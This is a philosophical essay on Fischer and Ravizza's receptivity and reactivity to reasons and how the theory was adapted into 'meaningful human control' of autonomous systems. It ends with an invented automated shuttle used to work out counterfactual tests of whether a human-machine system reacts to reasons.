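# Receptivity and reactivity to reasons as counterfactual tests of human-machine systems

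## What does it mean for a person to be receptive and reactive to reasons?

Reasons-responsiveness theories describe the control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. They share the idea that a responsible person acts from a process that is sensitive to reasons, so that with good enough reason to act differently, the person would at least sometimes have done so. The most influential version, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, divides this sensitivity into receptivity, the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and behaviour. Both capacities concern what a person would do in circumstances that may never come about, so we check for them by asking "what if" questions. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later asked similar questions about systems that combine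 people, machines and procedures, but Fischer and Ravizza were writing about individual people, and the theory is easiest to follow in that case.

### Control without alternatives

Responsibility traditionally has two components, knowledge and control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, accepts this division, but his theory covers only control. Most philosophers once assumed that control includes the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities, which says that nobody is responsible for an act they could not have avoided. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and leaves nobody able to do otherwise, then by this principle nobody is responsible for anything.

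To loosen the principle, Fischer starts with a driver who wants to turn right, signals, and steers the car to the right. Fischer calls this guidance control. If the driver could also have steered left, the driver has regulative control as well. Now suppose the steering has a hidden fault that would send the car to the right whatever the driver tried. Unaware of the fault, the driver turns right exactly as before, and the steering works normally. The driver still has guidance control but lacks regulative control.

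That driver still has some options, such as deciding to go left and failing. Frankfurt's example removes even these. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, makes Black a neurosurgeon who secretly puts a device into Jones's head while removing a brain tumour. A computer uses the device to monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones leans towards Jimmy Carter, the computer will make him decide to vote for Ronald Reagan, and he will do so. Jones decides for Reagan on his own, so the computer only monitors him. He could not have voted for Carter, but he seems just as responsible for his vote as if Black had never operated. Frankfurt explains this by saying that the lack of an alternative played no part in why Jones acted as he did.

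Black needs some early sign to act on (Frankfurt imagined a twitch of the face), so one reply is that Jones could at least have given the other sign. Peter van Inwagen argued more carefully that a vote forced by the computer would have had different causes and so would have been a different event, which means Jones could have avoided the particular vote he cast. Fischer answers that the possibility of something different happening does not amount to an ability to do something different. If the computer had intervened, it would have overridden Jones's reasoning, and it is hard to see how that possibility could be the source of his responsibility. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace both suspected Fischer of simply decreeing which alternatives count, and Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, concedes that his arguments are preliminary and partial. But van Inwagen's reply still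 leaves Jones responsible for the particular vote he cast. The dispute is over why he is responsible, and a theory of guidance control needs little more from the example than the verdict that a device that never intervenes does not excuse him.

### Why the test holds the mechanism fixed

The same example is a problem for the simplest kind of reasons-responsiveness theory, in which responsiveness depends on how Jones, the whole person in his actual circumstances, would respond to other reasons. If he had learned something damning about Reagan, the device in his head would still have ensured that he voted for Reagan. By that test Jones is unresponsive to reasons, although his actual decision may have been as thoughtful as anyone's.

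The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the solution is to consider only the features of the person that caused the action, which are called the mechanism. Jones's vote came from ordinary deliberation, so the test is to imagine him deliberating in the same way, but without the device and with the damning news. If he would then have voted for Carter, the mechanism that actually operated is responsive to reasons.

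Removing the device can be defended on the grounds that the question is what actually produced Jones's vote, and the device played no part in that. The removal may look like cheating, since only the device prevented a favourable result for Jones. But if the device did intervene, electrical stimulation would produce the vote, and we would learn nothing about Jones's deliberation from the outcome.

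Fischer says that by "mechanism" he means roughly "way", and he relies on our intuitions about clear cases of the same way and a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* objects that this gives no principle for telling one mechanism from another. It sees an advantage in Ishtiyaque Haji's version, which specifies that we hold fixed the desire that moves the person to act and the person's scheme of values. The objection doesn't affect Jones's case, because deliberation and electrodes are different mechanisms on any account, but it would matter if, say, exhaustion or fear had changed how he deliberated. Carolina Sartorio would do without mechanisms. She argues that the actual causes of an action already include the absence of reasons against it. If she is right, the absence of damning news is among the causes of Jones's vote, and those causes reflect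 his sensitivity to reasons.

Fischer uses the "what if" scenarios to describe a disposition of the process that actually took place, so they can matter even if Jones has no access to any of them. Salt in a jar that nobody can open is still soluble, because "it would dissolve in water" describes the salt as it is now, whether or not it can get to any water. In the same way, "deliberating as he did, he would have switched to Carter on hearing the news" describes the deliberation that took place. It does not imply that Jones had the power to bring the news about or escape the device. A fully deterministic process can have such dispositions, which is why Fischer holds that determinism is compatible with responsibility whether or not it rules out doing otherwise. He does not want our standing as responsible agents to depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature carry probabilities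 of 99% or 100%.

### The definitions

As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) summarise the theory in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a person exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Ownership is a separate condition, which people meet by coming to see themselves as the source of their behaviour and as fair targets for praise and blame. It excludes, for instance, a well-functioning mechanism that someone else has secretly implanted. Moderate reasons-responsiveness consists of regular receptivity and at least weak reactivity.

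Both parts use the term "sufficient reason to do otherwise", which is a consideration strong enough to justify acting differently than the person did. A mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons when it meets two conditions.

1. There are possible scenarios in which
   - (i) the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise,
   - (ii) the same kind of mechanism operates, and
   - (iii) the person recognises that sufficient reason.
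2. These scenarios, taken together, make up an understandable pattern of recognition.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate this with someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. The first condition holds if the buyer, thinking in the same way, would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, because one such scenario is enough. But suppose the same buyer would not have seen $6 million as too much. Anyone who understands why $5 million is too high can understand that $6 million is too, so the recognition at $5 million begins to look like an accident. Unless something explains the difference, the second condition fails and the buyer is not responsible for the $50 purchase. The buyer's responsibility can depend on prices nobody offered, odd as that seems, because the scenarios are used to find out what kind of process led to the purchase.

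Recognizing more reasons would not necessarily make the pattern any saner. McKenna, a philosopher who has written at length on the theory, illustrates this with a woman called Edwina, who would treat a man called Edward differently only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

In a passage quoted by Coates and Swenson (2012) in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza say that a pattern is understandable if it would make sense to a third party who understands the person's values and beliefs. They imagine an interview after the event, though the person need only be disposed to explain the pattern. The test takes the person's own values into account, so a billionaire who lives for music might see nothing wrong with a price that would horrify everyone else, provided that still higher prices would at some point begin to count.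 As McKenna describes the interviewer, however, he or she is sane and reasonable, and the interview should show that the person is in touch with reality, so consistency alone is not enough for a delusion to pass. Since everyone misses some reasons, Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect regularity, and they leave it to judgment how much to require.

Some of the reasons a person can recognise must be moral. A buyer who judges prices perfectly but could never see harm to somebody as a reason against a purchase does not qualify.

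Recognising a reason is one thing and acting on it another, and the definition of weak reactivity adds the second to the first. A mechanism is weakly reactive to reasons when there is at least one possible scenario in which

1. the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise,
2. the same kind of mechanism operates,
3. the person recognises that sufficient reason, and
4. the person chooses to do otherwise, and does otherwise, for that reason.

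The first three clauses only pick out one of the scenarios that already count towards receptivity. The fourth adds a further requirement, particularly in its last three words. Suppose the price were $5 million and the buyer went home without a ticket because the box office had closed. This scenario would not count, even though the outcome would be right, because the price would not be the buyer's reason for going without a ticket. The reason in the fourth clause does not have to be a moral one, so a person who can see moral reasons but would be swayed only by money can still satisfy the definition.

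### Between too strict and too lax

Fischer and Ravizza settled on this combination after rejecting two others. One was strong reasons-responsiveness, which requires that, with the mechanism held fixed, the person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise if there were one, and would act on it. Suppose the concertgoer had promised the $50 to his sister for her rent, knew that this was a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, and bought it anyway. He fails the strong test because he did not act on that reason, so he would not be responsible for breaking his promise. The test would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong, which makes it useless in a theory of responsibility.

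Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. It sets no condition on the pattern of reasons they recognise, so the buyer who would refuse at $5 million, but at no other price, passes. McKenna points out that Fischer proposed this version in 1994 only as a first approximation. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) judge the strong standard too strong and the weak one too weak, and put moderate reasons-responsiveness in between. This standard still requires only one scenario in which the person acts on a sufficient reason, but it also requires them to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. It therefore excludes the buyer, while the man who spends his sister's rent now counts as responsible, provided that he would recognise reasons in such a pattern and some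 sufficient reason would have stopped him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement describes a similar case, in which a woman named Matilda is waltzing and having the time of her life. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000 or more. If she were told that her mother was badly hurt and needed her, she might keep dancing even while saying that she really ought to go. She would recognise that reason without reacting to it. The theory still counts her as responsible, because her sensitivity to reasons is fairly sane overall.

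### Why recognition needs a pattern and reaction does not

The definitions thus require recognition across a coherent range of scenarios, but reaction in only one. Fischer and Ravizza justify this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to any of them. On this view, reactivity is a single, general capacity to act on recognised reasons. One successful reaction therefore shows that the person had the capacity even on the occasion when they ignored a reason, which is the occasion that matters when we ask whether to blame them.

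The contrast with recognition is somewhat plausible. A person has to understand money to see that a ticket costs too much, and has to understand something quite different to see that a remark will hurt a friend. Recognizing one of these reasons is therefore poor evidence that the person can recognize the other, and an isolated success may be a fluke.

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept what the doctrine implies about Fred, whose agoraphobia kept him from his daughter's wedding and who would leave his house only for something as frightening as a fire. They say that since he would react to the fire, his mechanism could have responded to the wedding too, and he is morally responsible for staying at home. They add that being responsible does not make him blameworthy, and they would not be inclined to blame him. Many critics reject the inference from one reaction to a general capacity,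 and Fischer has since said that he could give up the doctrine without losing his main claims. Fischer and Ravizza never extended the doctrine to receptivity, so their account allows for local blindness of the kind Todd and Tognazzini describe in Tony, who can see everyone's pain as a reason except one person's.

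## How did a test of persons become a test of human-machine systems?

A dispute about weapons led others to apply Fischer and Ravizza's theory about individual people to machines. In 2013 Richard Moyes, of the NGO Article 36, urged the British government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and asked that individual attacks stay under "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, credits Moyes with the phrase but notes that he and Article 36 said little about what it required.

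Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory. They wanted control that would make it fair to hold somebody responsible. They thought having a person "in the loop" was not enough, since that person's whole job might be to press a button when a light comes on. They chose guidance control as their model partly because it does not rest on a power that only humans have. If responsibility required a power to escape ordinary causes, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility. Guidance control instead depends on how sensitive a process is to reasons, so it can apply to processes that run partly through machines.

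### From one mind to a whole system

Their argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Whether people control an action depends on how the mechanism behind it would respond to reasons.
2. The mechanism behind a human decision need not lie entirely inside one person's head.
3. When people act by means of an autonomous system, that system can therefore be part of the mechanism.
4. So we can ask whether the whole mechanism, including the people, the machine and the interfaces between them, is responsive to reasons.

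The second step relies on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a mind can extend into things outside the body. Many people would reject that, but the argument doesn't need so strong a claim. A commander who orders an air strike acts through radios, staff and aircraft. We can ask whether the strike would have gone ahead if a scout had reported a school at the target, without deciding whether the radio is part of anyone's mind.

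A more serious difficulty is that Fischer and Ravizza's cases involve one person who recognises the reason, acts on it and takes the blame. In a human-machine system (the people, machines, interfaces and procedures that jointly produce an outcome), three different parties may do these things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with blame through a separate condition, tracing, which requires at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. To explain how the whole system could respond to a reason, they borrowed an idea from the theory of knowledge.

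### Nozick's two conditionals

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if their belief would change if the facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis match. A viewer watching Federer close in on victory over Nadal in the Wimbledon final goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is the champion and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it hardly counts as knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

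Nozick therefore required more than a true belief in a proposition P. He added two conditions:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

If B(P) stands for "the person believes P" and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", the conditions are ¬P □→ ¬B(P) and P □→ B(P). This differs from the ordinary "if–then" of logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. On that reading, "if Federer lost, the viewer does not believe he won" would be true just because Federer did not lose. The truth of Nozick's conditional depends instead on what the viewer would have believed if Federer had lost.

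Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then put a method in the believer's place. Suppose a soldier uses some method M to find out whether children are present at a target. M tracks the presence of children if two things hold:

- If no children were present and the soldier used M, M would not indicate children.
- If children were present and the soldier used M, M would indicate them.

They write that M would "believe" that children are present. It is safer to say that M registers the children, because a camera can register a child without understanding what a child is. Here, "registers" means that M takes in the children's presence in a way that can affect what the system does.

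Both conditionals are necessary. A detector that reports children everywhere will never miss one, but it would also report them at an empty site. One that never reports children avoids that error but misses every child who is there. Both conditionals also hold M fixed while the facts vary, as Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed while the reasons vary. This is probably why the two theories are so easy to combine.

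### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Even if a weapon could detect children perfectly, that would not determine what it does after finding them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require two kinds of tracking. The system must keep its users' beliefs in line with the facts, and it must also track and act on the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. Suppose the people at the target were instead young men carrying explosives, whom the commanders could in principle treat as a legitimate target. The system would have to detect the difference and, if that difference changed the commanders' reasons, change its behaviour accordingly.

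A system can meet one of these demands and fail the other. A weapon might identify every child correctly and fire anyway. Or its designers might have programmed it never to fire near children, but its cameras might mistake children for adults. Often, though, a mistake about the facts also keeps the system from acting on human reasons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a British naval defence system in the Falklands War classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because Exocets were French, although Argentina had fired this one. The commanders had reason to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system could not act on that reason because it sorted missiles by type.

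These demands lead to the tracking condition. A system is under meaningful human control only if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant moral reasons of humans, no matter how many layers of software and hardware separate those humans from the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to a person acting under the influence of a phobia or a strong drug, whose mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally control it.

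### What changed on the way

Tracking descends from Fischer and Ravizza's reasons-responsiveness but is a different condition. Fischer and Ravizza defined receptivity and reactivity separately and set a different standard for each. The 2018 definition uses only the word "responsive", which makes failures harder to describe. If an automated car hits a pedestrian, its sensors may have missed her, or they may have registered her and the brakes may have failed. In the original theory, the first would be a failure of receptivity (recognising a reason) and the second a failure of reactivity (acting on one), whereas "not responsive" covers both. The double demand separates the things a system must respond to (facts and human reasons), but it does not separate receptivity from reactivity, which are stages in responding to any one of them.

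The standard also became stricter. Fischer and Ravizza require a reaction in only one scenario, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system's behaviour to change as human reasons change. For example, they describe an agoraphobic who stays indoors while somebody in the street needs rescuing, and suggest that his mechanism may not be responsive enough. Fischer and Ravizza would call him reactive, like Fred, if a fire would drive him out of the house.

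There is a good case for the stricter standard. Fischer and Ravizza kept theirs low to avoid excusing people who knowingly do wrong, a concern that doesn't apply to braking software. An automated bus could meet their standard by stopping in just one possible scenario, and few people would board it on that basis. But if a system had to respond every time, a single failure would show that it was not under meaningful human control, and failures are when people most want to know who was in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by requiring the system to track reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, with a threshold that depends on its purpose.

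The original theory has no counterpart to the words "demonstrably and verifiably". Jones's deliberation about his vote was responsive to reasons whether or not anyone could have shown it. Under the 2018 definition, a system that would respond perfectly still fails if nobody can establish that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that engineers could turn into design requirements, and a requirement that nobody can check is of little use. They also hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

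### Whose reasons count?

The many people involved with a vehicle or a weapon may want different things. The 2018 definition requires only that the reasons be human, so a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them.

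The reasons need not be good ones either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They count the weapon as tracking because it responds to the commander's wrong reasons. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions the *moral* reasons *relevant* in the circumstances. They accept that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about which systems satisfy it.

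Wood doubts that control requires tracking reasons at all. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at whatever feels like 72°F to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although he is expecting a colleague whose medical condition makes the cold risky. The thermostat has not tracked his moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood thinks it is plainly still under his control and he has just forgotten about his colleague. He concludes that people can control a system through limits they set beforehand, even if they cannot intervene later.

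The example is less damaging if Wood himself is part of the system. If he had remembered his colleague that morning, he would have changed the setting and the room would have stayed warm. So Wood and the thermostat together are at least somewhat responsive to the colleague's health, and the failure was in Wood's memory, which is roughly where he puts it. But this defence works only for the whole system, since testing the thermostat alone would give a different result.

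In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged the many candidate reasons on a scale from proximal (near to the action) to distal (far from it). For example, a driver may turn right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, or because she wants to sleep well and do her job properly the next day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distance depends partly on time and partly on breadth. An intention to brake now is proximal, a plan to get home safely is more distal, and laws and social norms are more distal still.

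Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It did not respond to his more distal reason, which was to arrive alive. Besides failing to detect the lorry, it could not act on the fact that he was not going to step in. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, if it makes the car better at serving people's plans.

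They also suggest that a system could, as one policy among several, follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. A car following this rule would steer around a wreck that its driver could not see in the fog, overriding her steering because a crash would conflict with her plan to get home. But a reason's distance is a poor guide to its importance, so someone still has to weigh the reasons. If a passenger collapses and somebody shouts for the car to stop, stopping is the proximal reason and arriving on time is the more distal one. The rule gives the right answer only if someone has also included an even more distal norm of protecting life.

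### Reasons in the head and reasons in the world

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that intentions, plans and norms are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. She could also err by failing to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. This distinction is independent of the proximity scale, because people can be mistaken about both their immediate and their distant reasons.

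Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to separate people in control of themselves from people who are, for example, hypnotised or addicted. A drug addict acts on her motivating reasons, but she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. If tracking only required a system to follow people's motivating reasons, it would lose its connection with the theory that made it plausible.

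Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp might answer that an adult's request is itself a fact in favour of taking him there, even when the trip is a bad idea. The car would then still be responding to a normative reason, but it would be harder to say what doesn't count as one.

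Veluwenkamp also finds a problem in his own proposal, and his argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. Some reasons are agent-relative, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is *my* mother, while agent-neutral reasons hold for everybody. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone has the same reason to bring about the most happiness.

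1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part, because a reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer.
4. So meaningful human control, understood in this way, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

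Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the account. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and justify the tracking condition some other way. Or they could give up the second premise and rely on tracing alone for responsibility, the option he prefers.

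Baum and colleagues defend the second premise by tying reasons to roles. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Confidentiality may matter for reasons that anyone could share, but the agent should track it as an obligation she has as a member of her institution, so the reason is clearly hers. They admit that this restricts the account to cases where somebody has such a role. Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler for a test of responsiveness, because whether a bus would have stopped for a child does not depend on whether the reason to stop was the operator's or the designer's.

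### Recent versions of tracking

Writers in 2025 and 2026 still treat tracking as a counterfactual test but describe the required response differently. Kozlovski says that a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. This restores something like the division between receptivity and reactivity, with weighing in between. He adds that reasons do not always settle a choice. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may have good reasons for each, though neither career is better and the two are not equally good. When a system faces such a choice, no single output would show that it is tracking the reasons.

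For Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would have changed what the system did. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it would include a car that sped up whenever a child stepped into the road. The change in behavior must also be one that the reason supports.

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes tracking as responsiveness to reasons that human agents *provide*. This is narrower than Veluwenkamp's reading, because a child in the road is a reason to brake even if nobody has told the car so. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) add human reasons to an AI model's instructions and look for observable, systematic changes in its driving decisions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) limits tracking to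 a "moral operational design domain", adapting the engineers' term for the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Outside that domain, the system should properly hand control and responsibility to people.

### The shuttle

An invented example shows what these ideas mean for a test. An automated shuttle bus runs between a railway station and a hospital. Its sensors observe the road, and software called the planner chooses its path and speed. A remote operator watches several shuttles on a screen and can stop any of them. A control room sets the rules for the shuttles and the operator, including when the operator must step in.

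The shuttle's output is what it does on the road, such as moving off, slowing down or stopping. An alarm on the operator's screen is not an output, and neither is a braking command that never reaches the brakes.

The configuration consists of the software version, the hardware, the staffing, the roles and the rules. It takes the place of a person's mechanism, so a test must hold it fixed. If the company gives each operator ten shuttles to watch instead of three, it has created a new configuration without changing the software, and earlier results may no longer apply. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would also include the roads and the traffic laws in the system. That is reasonable when designing a transport network, but a test has to vary something, and this one varies the road, the weather and the people outside the shuttle.

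Under the double demand, the shuttle should behave differently if the humans' reasons were different. But people often change what a machine does by changing its rules, which belong to the configuration. So we have to separate standing rules from the messages that people send under them. The control room's power to impose a temporary speed limit is part of the configuration, while a particular limit, sent on the morning of a school fair, is an input. We can therefore test whether the same configuration would have slowed the shuttle if the control room had sent that limit.

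A sufficient reason to do otherwise is a fact strong enough to justify a different output from the actual one. Suppose the shuttle leaves a stop on time with nobody nearby. A child crouching in front of its wheels would have been a sufficient reason to stay put, even if neither the sensors nor the operator had detected the child. A man running for the shuttle from 50 metres away is some reason to wait, but patients on board have appointments to keep, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that reason is sufficient. The testers have to settle such cases beforehand, using the law, the operating rules or argument. They cannot rely on how the planner scores a late passenger, because the planner is part of what they are testing.

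## When does a whole system react to a reason?

A weakly reactive person would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it in at least one possible scenario. In the shuttle, no single part has to do both. A laser scanner may detect a child, software may select a response, and an operator in another town may press the button. A definition of reactivity for the whole system has to allow different parts to carry out these steps.

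A configuration is weakly reactive to reasons if there is at least one possible scenario in which

1. there is a sufficient reason for a different output from the actual one,
2. the same configuration operates,
3. at least one component, human or machine, registers that reason, and
4. the output changes in the way the reason calls for, because the component registered it.

These clauses follow the four that Todd and Tognazzini give for a person. "Registers" replaces "recognises" so the definition can cover a scanner, and "because" replaces "for that reason", since the operator may be the only component that can have a reason in mind.

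Suppose again that the shuttle leaves a stop on time with nobody nearby. In the test scenario, a child is crouching in front of the wheels. The scanner detects her, the planner withholds the command to move, and the shuttle stays where it is, so all four clauses hold.

If the object had been a plastic bag, staying put would not have been evidence of reactivity, because a bag is not a sufficient reason to delay a shuttle full of patients. An oversensitive shuttle could stop fifty times a day without giving any such evidence. If a child were in front of a shuttle parked for the night, its staying still would not be evidence either, because it would have stood still anyway. The comparison has to start from a run in which the shuttle did something that would have been wrong if the new fact had been true.

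Holding the configuration fixed excludes reactions that the testers cause by changing the system. If the company puts an engineer on board for a demonstration and the engineer pulls the brake, we learn nothing about how the shuttle would react with its usual staff. By contrast, a backup computer belongs to the configuration if the company has installed it and its software specifies when it takes over, even if it has never had to run.

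### Does it matter which component registers the reason?

The definition doesn't depend on which part of the system registers the reason. The scanner, the operator or a pressure strip on the bumper could register the child, just as a concertgoer can read the price of a ticket or hear it from the clerk.

The case is slightly harder when a passenger sees the child and presses the emergency button, because the configuration includes staff but not passengers. We can treat the button as the component and the press as a message about the child, just as a commander can learn about a school from a scout's report. The system can then meet the clause on registering, but only in scenarios where someone on board happens to be looking out of the front window.

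For almost any practical purpose, though, testers should record which component caused each stop. If the operator makes every successful stop, the shuttle's reactivity depends on how many screens she is watching and how tired she is, whereas if the scanner does, it depends on whether its lens is clean. Where each component's signal goes also matters, because a system can register a reason and still fail to act on it in time. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian and then struck and killed her.

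### Stops that happen by coincidence

Suppose the operator sees the child on her screen, but a low battery shuts down the motor before she can press anything. A component of the system registered the reason and the shuttle stayed put, but the child's presence didn't cause it to stay. The word "because" in the last clause excludes this case, which resembles that of the buyer who goes home without a ticket when the box office has closed.

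To test whether the shuttle stayed still because a component registered the child, we can imagine the same scene with the child present but no component registering her. If the shuttle would then have moved off, the registering made the difference. If the battery was flat, the shuttle would have stayed still anyway, so it didn't stay because a component registered her.

To test whether the whole system reacts to the child, we need to imagine every component missing the child at once. Suppose the scanner and the operator would each have stopped the shuttle without the other. If only the scanner had missed the child, the shuttle would still have stopped, so the scanner seems to have contributed nothing. The same reasoning applies to the operator. We would then have to conclude that the shuttle stopped for no reason connected with the child, which is absurd.

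Even the better comparison can mislead. Suppose the planner holds the shuttle at the stop because of the child, but the battery would have failed a second later. The shuttle would have stayed there even without her, but she was still the reason it stayed. Here the testers need a log of which command reached the motor first. Similarly, in Frankfurt's example, Jones votes on his own, although Black's device would otherwise have produced the same vote.

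A system can stop because of the right fact without anyone having guided the stop. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, raises a related problem, arguing that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are not sufficient for guidance control. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) In the counterexample, an agent acts intentionally, through a suitably responsive process that the agent has taken responsibility for, yet intuitively does not guide the action.

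This does not show that the "for that reason" clause is wrong, because the clause describes what would happen in some possible scenario, whereas Ovenden's complaint concerns the action the agent actually performs. A process could therefore satisfy the clause and still be open to the complaint. But the counterexample does suggest a limit on what we can learn from the system version. A device might read the operator's face, infer that she has judged a stop necessary, and brake for her when she freezes. The shuttle would stop because she registered the child, so the system would have reacted, but it is much less clear whether *she* would have controlled the stop.

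### Stops that come too late

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, when a child runs out 10 metres ahead. If the brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, the shuttle needs about 5.1 metres to stop once braking begins.

The scanner can start the brakes within half a second. The shuttle covers 2.8 metres in that time and stops after 7.9 metres in total, short of the child. Suppose instead that only the operator sees her, and that two seconds pass while the picture arrives, the operator reacts and the signal travels back. The shuttle covers 11.1 metres in that time and hits the child at full speed.

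In the second case the output did eventually change because a component registered the child. But the reason required the shuttle to stop before reaching her, and it didn't. The testers therefore have to include a deadline in their description of the output, such as "stops short of the child", because "brakes" is too vague.

Some cases are intermediate. With a delay of one second, the shuttle would hit the child at about 7 km/h, which is far better than 20. This seems to be a reaction of some kind, because the child's presence is also a reason to hit her as gently as possible if a collision is unavoidable. But it is not a successful reaction to the reason for stopping before reaching her. Testers who want to count the slower impact should list it as a separate output before the test, or they will be tempted to count it only after a bad result.

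A shuttle that stops too late in one scenario can still be reactive, because the test requires only one scenario in which it stops in time. Stopping through the operator takes a little over 16 metres in total, so it would work for a child 20 metres away. A shuttle that relied entirely on the operator would therefore pass the test, even though it would be certain to hit any child who ran out at 10 metres.

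### A stop button is almost enough

Even a shuttle without the scanner, the planner or the cameras that feed the planner would be weakly reactive to reasons. It would run blindly along its route at the timetable speed, and its operator would have only a video screen and a stop button. In some possible scenario, she is watching the right screen at the right moment, sees a child far enough ahead and presses the button, which satisfies all four clauses.

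Weak reactivity does exclude some systems, such as an unguided rocket after launch or a shuttle whose stop button is disconnected. But any system with a working stop button and somebody who might press it seems to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a condition more demanding than the mere presence of a person in the loop, and weak reactivity alone hardly provides one.

If one successful reaction is enough to make a person reactive to reasons, nearly everyone with an addiction qualifies. *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction* (Burdman, 2021) collects evidence that even people with severe addictions respond to some incentives. Heavy smokers often manage not to smoke during flights. In experiments that force a choice, people with addictions may take money instead of drugs, and some treatments work by paying patients to abstain. Some people deliberately go through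 withdrawal so that the drug will have a stronger effect afterwards and they can spend less on it. Burdman therefore treats control as a matter of degree.

### Fred and the fire

The philosopher Alfred Mele raised the same worry about Fischer and Ravizza's theory with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who missed his daughter's wedding. Fred has not left his house in ten years, although his family have often tried to persuade him and offered him many incentives. If the house had caught fire on the wedding day, he would have left it and heroically gone on to the ceremony. Mele specifies that the fire would move Fred in the right sort of way, so the case does not depend on a coincidence like the closed box office.

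Fred therefore passes the test of weak reactivity. But he is not to blame for having the phobia, and Mele doubts that he is morally responsible for staying at home.

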